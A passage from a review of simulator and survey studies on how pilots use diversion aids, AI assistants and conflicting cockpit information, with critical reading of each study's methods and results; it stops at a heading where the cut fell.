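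Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or saw no use in them. One worried that a crew would too easily start thinking "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Two others worried that they would waste time double-checking the computer. Four pointed out that an aid does not forget things under pressure and might suggest a good airport that the crew doesn't know well.

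One pilot compared the problem to a captain announcing a favourite airport and then asking for objections. The first officer will probably raise none, so a good captain lets the first officer speak first. Several pilots wanted the aid to show its recommendation only after they had made up their minds.

All of them accepted the hints, though seven insisted that a highlight has to make sense. The earlier *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used clickable mock-ups, and pilots there also seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to ranked suggestions. But the pilots in the hints group who shifted away from choosing Berlin show that people can readily accept a hint and still be misled by it.

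Only three pilots asked why the aid recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked what its numbers included. They wanted to know whether the flying time covered the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for the failed system. Explaining the ranking formula would not answer these questions.

### Reasons for a risk score

*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an experiment for the US Air Force with NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, a program that works out routes to possible runways and estimates the risk of each. In an earlier NASA simulator test, many pilots had preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind, and those who made poor choices for this reason tended to crash. The 2014 experiment tested whether showing pilots the risk,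 and the reasons for it, would change how they judged their options.

Twelve airline pilots worked through six diversions around Denver, two with each of three displays. The first display gave only facts, such as weather, runways and airport facilities. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 34 percent. The third added short reasons, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing. The pilots clicked through slides without flying anything or facing a time limit. They rated each option's safety and ranked the options from best to worst. The slides listed the airports in random order, so the order did not reveal the planner's ranking.

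In three of the six diversions, the planner had the same relevant facts as the pilot. In the other three it lacked something important, such as the news that a passenger was ill. Ho and colleagues compared the pilots' rankings with the planner's, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| | Facts only | With chance of success | With reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
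| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the first row, agreement with the planner is desirable, and the chance of success alone brought most of the gain. In the second row, pilots *should* depart from the planner, and the rise to 0.42 is what one would expect if the reasons were persuasive enough to make them forget what the planner lacked. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility, but also suggest that differences between the scenarios could explain the result. The changes were not statistically significant in either row. The study also had no independent right answer, and the "expert" ranking it used as a second comparison was an average of the participants' own rankings.

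Pilots trusted the planner significantly more when the display gave reasons than when it gave facts alone, and all 12 preferred the display with reasons. One said that it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". But the pilots rated their trust after each pair of diversions, and the planner could have performed well in both, one or neither. The ratings therefore can't show whether trust rose only when the planner performed well. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. They were lowest with the chance of success alone, and Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots may have relied on that number and looked less closely at the rest.

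### DLR's tests

Ten years later DLR ran its own comparison on explanations, and trust barely changed. Its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System began as an aid for emergencies, and Djartov and Würfel (2025) report in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* that pilots found that version helpful. Ternus (2024) adapted it for ordinary flights in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*. A timeline on the screen showed upcoming conditions such as icing, a closed taxiway or snow at the destination, and the system gave advice and listed nearby airports.

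Eighteen pilots tried the system in a simulator with flat screens in place of cockpit instruments, on one flight from Dublin to Munich and another from Madrid to Munich. Ternus wrote the system's messages by hand, since the AI did not exist yet. Only nine of the pilots could open extra pages giving the source of each message, a confidence level and the details behind each airport's rating.

Four questionnaires showed one significant difference in trust. After the second flight, pilots with explanations agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.78 versus 2.67 on a five-point scale). This could easily be due to chance, since there were dozens of questions and two rounds of answers. The pilots' actions and comments are more informative. Those without explanations asked where the weather information came from, and most of them tapped the airport status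 looking for details that weren't there. Several pilots with explanations forgot they could open them. Few could say how the confidence level would help them, and some thought they would need experience with the system before the number meant anything.

Sixteen of the 18 pilots wanted to use the system regularly. The system gave them no wrong advice, so the test couldn't show whether they would have caught any. Pilots often failed to notice a new message when the only lasting change was a number on an icon, yet several found the pop-up notices distracting.

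Pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had asked whether the figures allowed for the aircraft's fault, a question that another DLR project addressed. Schmitz and Buch (2023), in *DLR-Projekt NICo*, talked 11 pilots individually through two static cases on an online whiteboard. In one, an A320 loses a hydraulic system over the Bay of Biscay. In the other, movable surfaces on the front of the wing jam shortly before the approach to Dublin, with little spare fuel. A status page listed every effect of the failure, and pilots asked for whatever else they needed. The study helped to identify four criteria for DLR's next aid: distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and stop margin (the runway left after the aircraft stops). Six of the nine pilots who completed the final questionnaire said that having no colleague to discuss the case with had hampered their decisions.

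Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, then showed 14 pilots an aid that builds the failure into its calculations. In their first case a jammed rudder cuts the permitted crosswind to 15 knots. In the second, a hydraulic leak means that the crew can lower the landing gear but not raise it again, so the extra drag commits them to one region. The aid recalculates the stop margins and colours each runway green if the aircraft can land there and red if it can't, with the reason available on request. It ranks airports by how near they come to an ideal airport and how far they are from the worst one:

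score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from ideal).

Scores range from 0 for an airport that matches the worst to 1 for one that matches the ideal. Pilots rated most features favourably, and 11 approved of the aid's support in the hydraulic case. The main weakness was a bar chart comparing airports. Four pilots said its bars were harder to interpret because each was scaled to the largest value in its column.

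The pilots took part by video call and could not operate the software. Paul and colleagues had no comparison group and did not time decisions. They avoided urgent failures because they expected pilots in a hurry to take the next suitable airport without much use of the aid. Zhang and colleagues saw much the same behavior in their heart attack scenario.

A follow-up used a full-motion A320 simulator, where seven two-pilot crews dealt with jammed flaps in bad weather. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, report an average workload of 7.41 on a scale from 0 to 100 and conclude that the aid lowers workload. No crew flew the scenario without the aid, so the score may only reflect an easy scenario.

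The same colour can mean different things in these prototypes. In Paul and colleagues' aid, red marks runways the aircraft can't use, while the red cells in Zhang and colleagues' aid included slightly wet runways that many pilots considered not critical. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a newer DLR aid that colours its top three airports green, yellow and pink in order of rank. Yellow marks the second-best airport in that aid, but in Zhang and colleagues' table it means that an airport barely meets a criterion.

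### Missing facts and untested hours

Pilots in several of these studies asked for information like what the aid lacked in the Hamburg scenario. In Ternus's test, six pilots wanted to see how much capacity nearby airports had and where other diverting aircraft were going. Thirteen of the 14 pilots in Paul and colleagues' study said its airline filter did not cover what an airline needs, and suggested additions included maintenance, medical care and ground handling. Niermann and colleagues' aid takes into account the capacity of airports and the surrounding airspace, so it might have rated Hanover lower.

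That would close one gap, but the aid also does not yet consider whether political conflict would strand the passengers, because the designers are still checking whether the data exist. Each factor added to the aid also makes it harder for pilots to suspect that another is missing. Niermann and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for a "good enough" airport, because if several airports were marked as very useful, pilots would go back to doing the full analysis themselves. Going by Zhang and colleagues' evidence, pilots remember the traffic when they do that analysis.

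None of these studies measured fatigue. Ho and colleagues asked pilots to rest after every two scenarios so that tiredness would not affect the results. Zhang and colleagues' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and each scenario began a couple of minutes before the emergency. Pilots in the hints group therefore saw the display for only minutes at a time, although it is meant to run for the whole flight. They benefited from preparing in advance but did not have to watch the coloured cells for hours, as they would in service.

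## Simulator tests of assistants that warn, answer questions or share the flying

The diversion aids showed information on a screen for pilots to read. Other assistants issue warnings unprompted, answer spoken questions or carry out checklist steps. Their designers also have to decide when the assistant should speak and whether the pilot or the assistant should start the exchange. Few teams have tested such assistants with pilots. The most striking result comes from a simulated take-off in the Rocky Mountains.

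### A hot day at Telluride

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 pilots for two scenarios that recreated fatal accidents. Each pilot worked alone at a desktop simulator of a Beech G36, a single-engine propeller aircraft. The simulated aircraft was at Telluride airport in Colorado, at its maximum legal weight, in 39°C heat. Hot, thin air reduces engine power and the lift from the wings, so the aircraft performed as if it were at about 14,000 feet. Pilots normally take off into the wind, so a light wind from the east seemed to favour runway 09. But that runway slopes uphill towards a box canyon, and taking off in the opposite direction was safer.

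In the *engine-failure* scenario, the engine had lost some power, and the only sign was a gauge that showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots failed if they tried to take off.

In the *climb* scenario, the engine worked normally, and pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. They needed to keep the flaps up, a setting they could find in the aircraft's 419-page handbook. They also had to avoid pulling the nose up when the aircraft barely climbed, because doing so reduces speed and can cause a stall.

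One group flew with LISA, the Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive. LISA reads the aircraft's position, speed, engine revolutions and other data from the simulator, compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and issues short warnings in text and speech. During one pilot's climb scenario, it warned against runway 09, reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, and gave a good climbing speed after take-off.

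The other group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Arnold and colleagues gave it a searchable library of the aircraft's manuals, YouTube flying lessons and runway information. Pilots could type or speak to it, and were encouraged but not required to use it.

| Pilots who succeeded | With the language model | With LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure: stayed on the ground | 0% | 80% |
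| Climb: reached 14,500 feet | 36% | 100% |

All eleven pilots with the language model took off with the failing engine, stalled and hit the ground.

### An answer that pilots already believed

Nine of those eleven pilots did not consult the language model during the climb scenario. The two who did received wrong information about the flaps, lost control and crashed. Lowering the flaps slightly helps most training aircraft take off, and the model answered as if the same were true of the G36. But flaps add drag as well as lift, and in such thin air the G36 had little power to spare. The correct setting was in the handbook, and the model's library included the aircraft's manuals.

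Most of the pilots held the same false belief, probably because they had learned to fly in the same kinds of aircraft. The model's agreement was therefore almost worthless as evidence, like agreement between two displays that share a faulty sensor, but it would have seemed like independent confirmation to a pilot with doubts. In the Hamburg diversion, a recommendation seems to have kept pilots from thinking of the traffic. At Telluride, a pilot could ask the right question and still end up worse off, because the assistant that gave the advice was also the means of checking it.

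Arnold and colleagues attribute the other nine pilots' silence to frustration and lost trust after the engine-failure scenario. Many pilots disliked the model's long answers. There are also simpler explanations. A pilot flying alone has little chance to talk during take-off, and most of the crashes happened soon after it. The experimenters had also just told every pilot that the engine had failed in the previous scenario and that the right choice had been to stay on the ground. A pilot who had crashed with the model's help available had little reason to try it again.

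### Why LISA did better

The gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Arnold and colleagues do not state how many pilots flew with LISA. If 11 of the 23 had the language model, 12 remain, but no whole number of pilots out of 12 makes 80 percent, while eight out of ten would fit. Assuming groups of 11 and 10, the one-sided test that Zhang and colleagues used for their diversion experiment puts the chance of luck alone producing a gap at least this large at about 1 in 4,500 for the engine failure and 1 in 350 for the climb.

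The experiment had no group without an aid, so LISA could have looked good only because the language model did harm. The nine pilots who ignored the model during the climb offer a rough check. Four of them succeeded, while both pilots who consulted the model crashed. All ten pilots with LISA succeeded, and a difference this large between them and the nine would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. LISA probably did help, though the nine pilots chose not to use the model and are not a random sample.

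The same figures weaken the claim by Arnold and colleagues that the model "led directly" to two crashes. Five of the nine pilots who did not consult it also crashed. At that rate, two pilots flying without advice would both crash about 31 percent of the time. The wrong answer made the take-off harder, but these pilots might have crashed without it.

It is much less clear which feature of LISA helped, because the two assistants differed in timing, brevity, content, accuracy and the data they had. LISA received live readings from the simulator, while Arnold and colleagues describe giving the language model only a fixed description of the aircraft and the two airports. To get the language model's help with the failing engine, a pilot would have had to notice the low reading first, and by then would hardly have needed to ask. These differences make the result weak evidence about language models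 or conversation in general.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that combines a language model with live flight data, weather and aircraft documents in a simulator. An experimenter could isolate the effect of timing by giving one group LISA's warnings automatically and another group the same warnings only on request.

Both scenarios were also dangerous. The experiment included no ordinary take-off in which LISA should have issued no warning, so it could not reveal false alarms. A device that advised every pilot to stay on the ground would have been right every time in the engine-failure scenario. Arnold and colleagues also do not say whether LISA's archive still included the two accidents they recreated. If it did, LISA had an advantage that it would not have with a new kind of accident.

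Finally, the results leave out pilots who refused to fly. Refusing to fly a fully loaded aircraft on such a hot day was sensible, and arguably the best choice. Arnold and colleagues do not report how many pilots refused in each group. If cautious pilots refused more often in the language-model group, the pilots who remained in that group would have been more likely to crash whichever assistant they used.

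### Have newer models fixed the problem?

Models have improved since Claude 3 Opus. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tests them with a 300-question multiple-choice quiz, mostly on airport ground operations and regulations. The best score rose from the mid-60s in early 2024 to about 75 percent in early 2025 and 82.7 percent by June 2026. A small group of aviation professionals scored around 95 percent. Some of the remaining gap comes from mistakes in the answer key, since Brooker and Hughes corrected two and suspect a few more.

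*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle emergencies more directly than a quiz can. It had 12 models operate the switches of two simulated aircraft, a Cessna 172 and a twin-engine Piper. Each model tried each of the 73 tasks three times. To succeed, it had to complete every part of the procedure without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of attempts, but it succeeded all three times on only 53 percent of the tasks.

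Some of the failures closely resemble the flap error. The Piper's handbook requires the cowl flap, a vent that lets cooling air leave the engine, to be open during an engine fire. When an engine caught fire, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined closed it, and one gave the plausible-sounding reason that this would starve the fire of oxygen.

Yuan and colleagues grouped the 20 tasks from scenarios in which several models gave the same plausible but wrong reason. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at these tasks, compared with 80 percent on 20 other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models. Across all 12 models, better models made this kind of mistake less often, but they improved much more slowly on the misleading tasks than they did overall. Each 10-point rise in overall success went with a rise of about 4 points on the misleading tasks,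 compared with 14 points on the others.

These models had to work from memory, however, because Yuan and colleagues gave them no handbook. A model with the right page available might do far better, although Claude 3 Opus still went wrong with the manuals in its library. No pilots took part, so the benchmark cannot show how often a human would catch the mistake.

The closest comparable test with pilots took place in a real aircraft. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 with and without an iPad assistant that searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. The Telluride experiment had no unaided flights. The researchers also looked at which answers pilots trusted and what they asked next. Beach does not name the language model, and the researchers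 were still analysing the results in January 2026.

### Sharing the work

Some assistants, such as AIR-DA, are meant to take over part of a second pilot's job. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA in the EU-funded JARVIS project. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the assistant as a step towards flights with a reduced crew or a single pilot.

DLR tested the AIR-DA assistant in a simulator with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025 (DLR, 2025). During taxiing and take-off, the assistant followed the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. During cruise it supported decisions, and later it helped the pilot prepare for landing. Each pilot flew the same three situations with and without AIR-DA. DLR tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions, and measured workload and situation awareness. Comparing the eye-tracking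 and workload data can show whether a pilot who feels less busy also looks at the instruments less.

AIR-DA can't yet count as evidence for or against lower workload, because neither DLR's announcement of the trial nor the CORDIS article about it gives any figures. The CORDIS article, *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, reported in December 2025 that the team was still evaluating the data. The project's list of results on CORDIS now includes a validation report for each of its three assistants.

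A much smaller study, *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026), describes sharing the work in more detail. Four pilots were asked to imagine that their colleague had become incapacitated, and each dealt alone with an overheating engine in a simulated Airbus A330. An assistant worked through the engine shutdown checklist, and a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds before each action gave the pilot a chance to stop it. In different runs, the assistant showed its progress on the screen, read it aloud or physically moved the throttle.

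The pilots generally appreciated help with the shutdown, but they also had to watch the assistant, which took up some of the attention it was supposed to free. One complained, "I can't be PF [pilot flying] because I'm reading the ECAM [the checklist screen]." The same pilot worried about missing a step in the descent and about taking over a half-finished checklist.

Changing the length of the countdown might not have helped. One pilot found the checklist moved on too quickly to follow. Another said that during a longer delay, "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". With any countdown, the pilot has to keep to the assistant's timing. If the assistant waited for confirmation instead, the pilot could deal with the descent first, but an overwhelmed pilot might never confirm.

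The pilots also disagreed with the assistant's priorities. When an engine overheated at cruising altitude, they had time to think, and they wanted to plan the descent and talk to air traffic control before shutting the engine down. The assistant did not set the remaining engine to its maximum continuous thrust before shutting down the failing one, so the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. One pilot would have preferred to leave the overheating engine running. Because the assistant started a countdown to the shutdown instead of recommending it and leaving the decision to the pilot, a pilot who disagreed had to step in to stop it.

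The study cannot show how common these problems would be because it included only four pilots, all of whom had also advised on the design. It relied on interviews and did not test whether the assistant made the flight safer. It is useful because it identified problems that a questionnaire about overall workload would probably miss.

### Trust after a mistake

At Telluride, most pilots gave up on the whole assistant after one bad flight. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, which they call the *pull-down effect*, in laboratory studies of people who work with several automated devices. One unreliable device can lower people's trust in the others.

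Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether one faulty drone lowers pilots' trust in the others (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six simulated missions with four drones. They watched the drones for errors and then chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was faulty in four of the missions, but the pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no clear difference.

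With only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons himself called for replication. The task also made it easy to assign blame, because the pilots were looking for faults and could see which drone had one. When a single assistant explains clearances, suggests airports and reads checklists, pilots can't see separate parts to blame. After it gives a wrong answer about flaps, it is hard for them to know whether to trust its next answer, about fuel.

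The faulty drone also increased workload, while pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. Pilots may trust a drone because it is easy to supervise, or they may feel less busy because they have stopped checking it. Lower workload is a warning sign in the second case, so this result doesn't show that designers should raise trust to reduce workload.

### When to speak, and how much to say

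The basic weakness of an assistant that only answers questions is that a pilot may not know to ask. In the engine-failure scenario, the pilots who most needed help did not know that anything was wrong. An assistant therefore has to warn the pilot without being asked when it has evidence of a hazard the pilot may have missed, and it has to do so early enough for the warning to be useful. A warning about low engine power is useful on the runway, but it would have come too late after take-off from Telluride.

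The pilots in Saunders and colleagues' study objected to spoken checklist steps mainly because the voice and air traffic control could drown each other out. They saw more use for speech that drew attention to critical actions or a departure from the planned route. One pilot suggested a chime for completed steps. Another liked having a voice but wanted to be able to silence it while thinking.

The pilots disagreed about when the assistant should announce its own actions. One wanted to hear about an engine shutdown after it had happened, but was also uncomfortable that nobody was cross-checking. Another wanted the assistant to announce what it was doing so that the pilot could compare it with the checklist. Announcing an action beforehand is safer when the action is hard to reverse, because a report afterwards comes too late for the pilot to prevent a mistake.

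Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* gives this example of a LISA alert: "Indicated airspeed unreliable, establish level flight." It names the problem and an action in six words. Arnold and colleagues favour such alerts because crews can struggle to find the cause of a cascade of separate warnings, as on Air France Flight 447 and Qantas Flight 32. But an alert this short has no room for evidence, so if the airspeed reading were correct, the pilot would need a quick way to find out why LISA had flagged it as unreliable.

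The assistant could warn of the hazard briefly and let the pilot ask for the reasons when there is time. To keep their experiment simple, Arnold and colleagues did not combine LISA's warnings with a conversational aid. Another approach is to adjust the amount of help to the pilot's condition. *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, a review of earlier systems, describes a 2003 proposal called COGPIT, which would monitor the pilot's mental state and issue alerts or suggest corrections depending on how impaired the pilot seemed. It would need to distinguish a tired pilot who needs an alert from a busy one who might want quiet, and some brain signals rise in both.

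## Studies of pilots whose information sources disagree

When a warning from an assistant contradicts the instruments, the pilot has to decide which to act on. Researchers have studied such conflicts since the 1990s, mostly with technology much simpler than today's assistants. Some staged false alarms in simulators, and others asked pilots about conflicts they had experienced on real flights.

### A false engine fire

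Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who flew "glass" cockpits, where screens have replaced most of the dials. They flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine alerting system gave a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

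These pilots had other indicators in front of them when they shut down the engine, and they broke a rule they themselves endorsed. A shutdown is easy to defend if there is no time to check, because an airliner can keep flying with one engine off, while ignoring a real fire could be fatal.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that some of the pilots also "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire that had not been there, and used them to justify the shutdown. She calls this *phantom memory*, and it occurred again in a second experiment, published in 2001. She attributes it to experienced pilots' tendency to see what they expect to see. Because the pilots described the indicators only afterwards, they may have misread the panel at the time or filled in the gap later. A clearer display could prevent a misreading, but not a false memory that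 forms after the decision.

Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that told them when to press a button. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. The aid also missed six other events. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

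The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. It gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, but the students who used it estimated 82 percent. Telling pilots that an aid makes mistakes may therefore do little good, because these students already overestimated how often it did.

### Conflict under time pressure

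Mosier summarises an experiment that she and others published in 2007, in which pilots diagnosed problems from indicators that agreed or conflicted. When the indicators conflicted, pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant facts and made less accurate diagnoses. Conflicting indicators made the effect of time pressure worse.

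In the false-fire flights, the message gave pilots a diagnosis and a reason to hurry. The pilots in the 2007 experiment had to diagnose the problem themselves, which probably explains much of the extra checking. Pilots choosing an airport face the same difference when they start from a recommendation rather than from the weather and fuel.

The result also qualifies the model by Pittorie and colleagues, in which pilots who lack time typically skip the investigation, because pilots in the 2007 experiment investigated but stopped early. A pilot who has made a partial search may be harder to help than one who has made none, because the search feels like verification. *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) adds that pilots who met conflicts were often less confident in their decisions despite the extra checking. Lower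 confidence is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, but it can delay a necessary decision in an emergency.

### Naming the ice or naming the action

The diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight, which were too small to show whether recommendations mislead pilots more than hints do. An older experiment on icing comes closer to an answer. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by pulling back, so a wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

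Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for handling in-flight icing in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). A *status display* diagnosed the icing condition, and a *command display* recommended how to respond. Nine pilots flew with the status display, nine with the command display and nine with neither. Each pilot made 20 simulated approaches involving ice, and the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

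The status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was especially large with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays in dangerous work unless they can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

This experiment is better evidence on this question than Zhang and colleagues' study, although its groups of nine pilots were hardly larger. Each group flew 180 approaches, compared with 24 diversions in Zhang's study, and the experiment included both accurate and inaccurate advice. Repeated flights by the same pilot are not independent, so the experiment has less statistical power than it would with 180 separate pilots in each group.

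The conclusion about perfect reliability goes further than the result, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate command display prevents 10 stalls in every 100 icing encounters and an accurate status display prevents 8. When wrong, the command display causes 30 extra stalls per 100 and the status display causes 10. If the aid is right with probability *p*, the command display is better when

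10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 8*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must exceed about 0.91. An aid that was right 95 percent of the time would then justify commands, even though it was far from perfect.

This calculation treats the harm from a wrong command as fixed. If pilots check less as an aid's record improves, as Parasuraman and Manzey's theory predicts, the break-even point would rise. A designer would have to measure the harm with pilots who had used a reliable aid for months, because a simulator session cannot reproduce that experience.

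McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested another way to limit the damage. Their icing aid used a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

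Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. At that moment the aid's advice conflicts with the aircraft's behaviour, and a low confidence figure gives the pilot a reason to trust the behaviour over the advice. The figure helps only if it falls when the aid is likely to be wrong. If the network reported high confidence during an unfamiliar kind of icing, pilots would lose this reason to doubt its advice when they most needed it.

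### Which source pilots believe

*Examining Pilot Decision Making in Information-Rich Cockpits* (Carroll, Wilt and colleagues, 2019), a Florida Institute of Technology study for the FAA, investigated which information conflicts pilots meet in service and how they resolve them. The researchers interviewed seven airline pilots, three corporate pilots and three who flew light aircraft. Nine of the 13 said yes when first asked whether they had ever met conflicting information. All 13 said yes when asked specifically about weather, traffic and navigation, and some gave answers like "yes, all the time".

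| Type of conflict | Pilots who recalled one | Typical disagreement | Source they trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 | The aircraft's own radar against ground radar, a controller or a second radar on board | Mostly the aircraft's own radar |
| Traffic | 10 | The collision-avoidance system against a controller | Both equally |
| Navigation | 2 | A certified panel display against a tablet | Mostly the panel display |

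Carroll and colleagues suggest that pilots regard disagreements between information sources as a normal part of flying and settle them by consulting other sources. The pilots' most common reason for trusting a source was that its information was recent. But when they explained why they had acted on a source, 16 of the 35 reasons they gave were that it showed the more hazardous situation, and only eight were that they trusted it most.

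*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* (2021) surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots. Weather conflicts were again the most common, typically between a certified source in the panel and an uncertified tablet app. Most pilots said they acted on the certified source because they trusted it, their training and rules required them to use it, and it showed the greater hazard.

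Those reasons are hard to separate. If the panel usually shows the worse weather, a pilot who follows the panel and a pilot who follows the more alarming source will behave alike. Both studies also depend on pilots' memories and their explanations of their own behavior, both of which were unreliable in the false-fire flights.

Pittorie and colleagues summarise a review of four safety databases that found 56 information problems. Half were conflicts, and the rest involved missing, incomplete or ambiguous information. Pilots were more likely to investigate and change course when they met a conflict, and less likely to notice when information was missing or unclear.

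### The Boeing 737 flights

To observe behaviour directly, the Florida group put 35 airline pilots in a simulated Boeing 737. The pilots averaged almost 14,000 flying hours, far more than those in the diversion experiment. Each flew six short scenarios, and in three of them an uncertified tablet disagreed with the certified navigation display or the controller. The disagreements concerned airspace for one group of pilots, traffic for another and navigation for a third. Pittorie and colleagues' model used data from the 25 pilots in the airspace and traffic groups.

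Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues mainly varied how fully they integrated the tablet's information into the aircraft's panel. They found that pilots became more likely to detect and investigate a conflict as integration increased. This may be partly because of where pilots look. Two of the pilots' comments concerned the tablet's position, which was to the left of the main panel and further from the pilot's line of sight than in airline service. Other pilots credited the clear picture of the hazard, such as a red area that they recognised as temporarily closed airspace.

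In the traffic scenarios, the tablet showed a nearby aircraft in a different place from the collision-avoidance system. Airlines train their pilots to use the navigation display for traffic, and company rules can forbid showing traffic on the tablet at all. Some pilots still acted on the tablet when it showed an immediate danger. Afterwards, the researchers asked the pilots who had noticed a discrepancy whether they had thought there was one aircraft or two. A count of detections alone would include pilots who saw both symbols but concluded that there were two aircraft, and who therefore had no conflict to resolve.

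In the *airspace* scenarios, the tablet might show a closed area that the controller could not confirm and no other cockpit display could show. Pilots who detoured were being cautious about the closure, but they risked departing from a clear instruction. Some followed the controller because they feared a violation. Avoiding danger and obeying the rules favored different choices here, so these scenarios separate motives that the questionnaire combined, but there were too few comments on each side to establish which motive is stronger.

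Pittorie and colleagues left the *navigation* conflicts out of the model because these conflicts carried less risk, pilots responded differently to them, and some data were missing. The model is therefore least informative about the mild disagreements over position that a camera-based landing aid might cause on an ordinary approach.

An earlier NASA study, *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (Bliss, Fallon and colleagues, 2005), staged weather conflicts, which the Florida simulator did not. Fifteen two-pilot crews flew a route with two radar pictures, one from the aircraft and one from the ground network NEXRAD. The crews often flew around the weather. When the pictures disagreed, they trusted the aircraft's radar more but still used NEXRAD to fill in their understanding of the situation. A questionnaire about trust can easily miss that pilots also use the source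 they trust less.

### Which of these aids were AI

Most of the systems in these studies were not AI. The false engine-fire message, which the researchers programmed, came from a kind of alerting system that airliners had long carried. The weather radars, the collision-avoidance system and the tablet apps relayed or processed data by conventional means. The students in Skitka's study used a scripted aid. McGuirl and Sarter's neural network is the clear case of AI. Sarter and Schroeder's "smart icing system" similarly interpreted data for the pilot, so the study's results apply fairly directly to an AI that diagnoses faults.

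The false-fire result probably also applies to AI displays. The pilots' response did not depend on how the system had produced its message, and an AI could make the message more convincing by adding a fluent reason. The pilots' habits in choosing between sources apply less well, because they depend on knowing how each source fails. Pilots learn, for example, that NEXRAD is slow to update, but they have no similarly short list of weaknesses for a model that performs well on most icing and badly on some unusual combination of temperature and speed.

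An AI may also use the other sources as inputs, so its agreement with the aircraft's radar may not be independent confirmation. If the AI and the radar disagree, the AI may have found a real fault in the radar or made an error, and the pilot cannot tell which from the AI's output alone.

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people need to adjust how much they rely on AI when its performance changes or it conflicts with other sources. They need feedback to do this. Pilots in the icing simulator could feel the aircraft respond, but a pilot who detours around airspace reported as closed may never learn whether it was.

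### Four remedies and their costs

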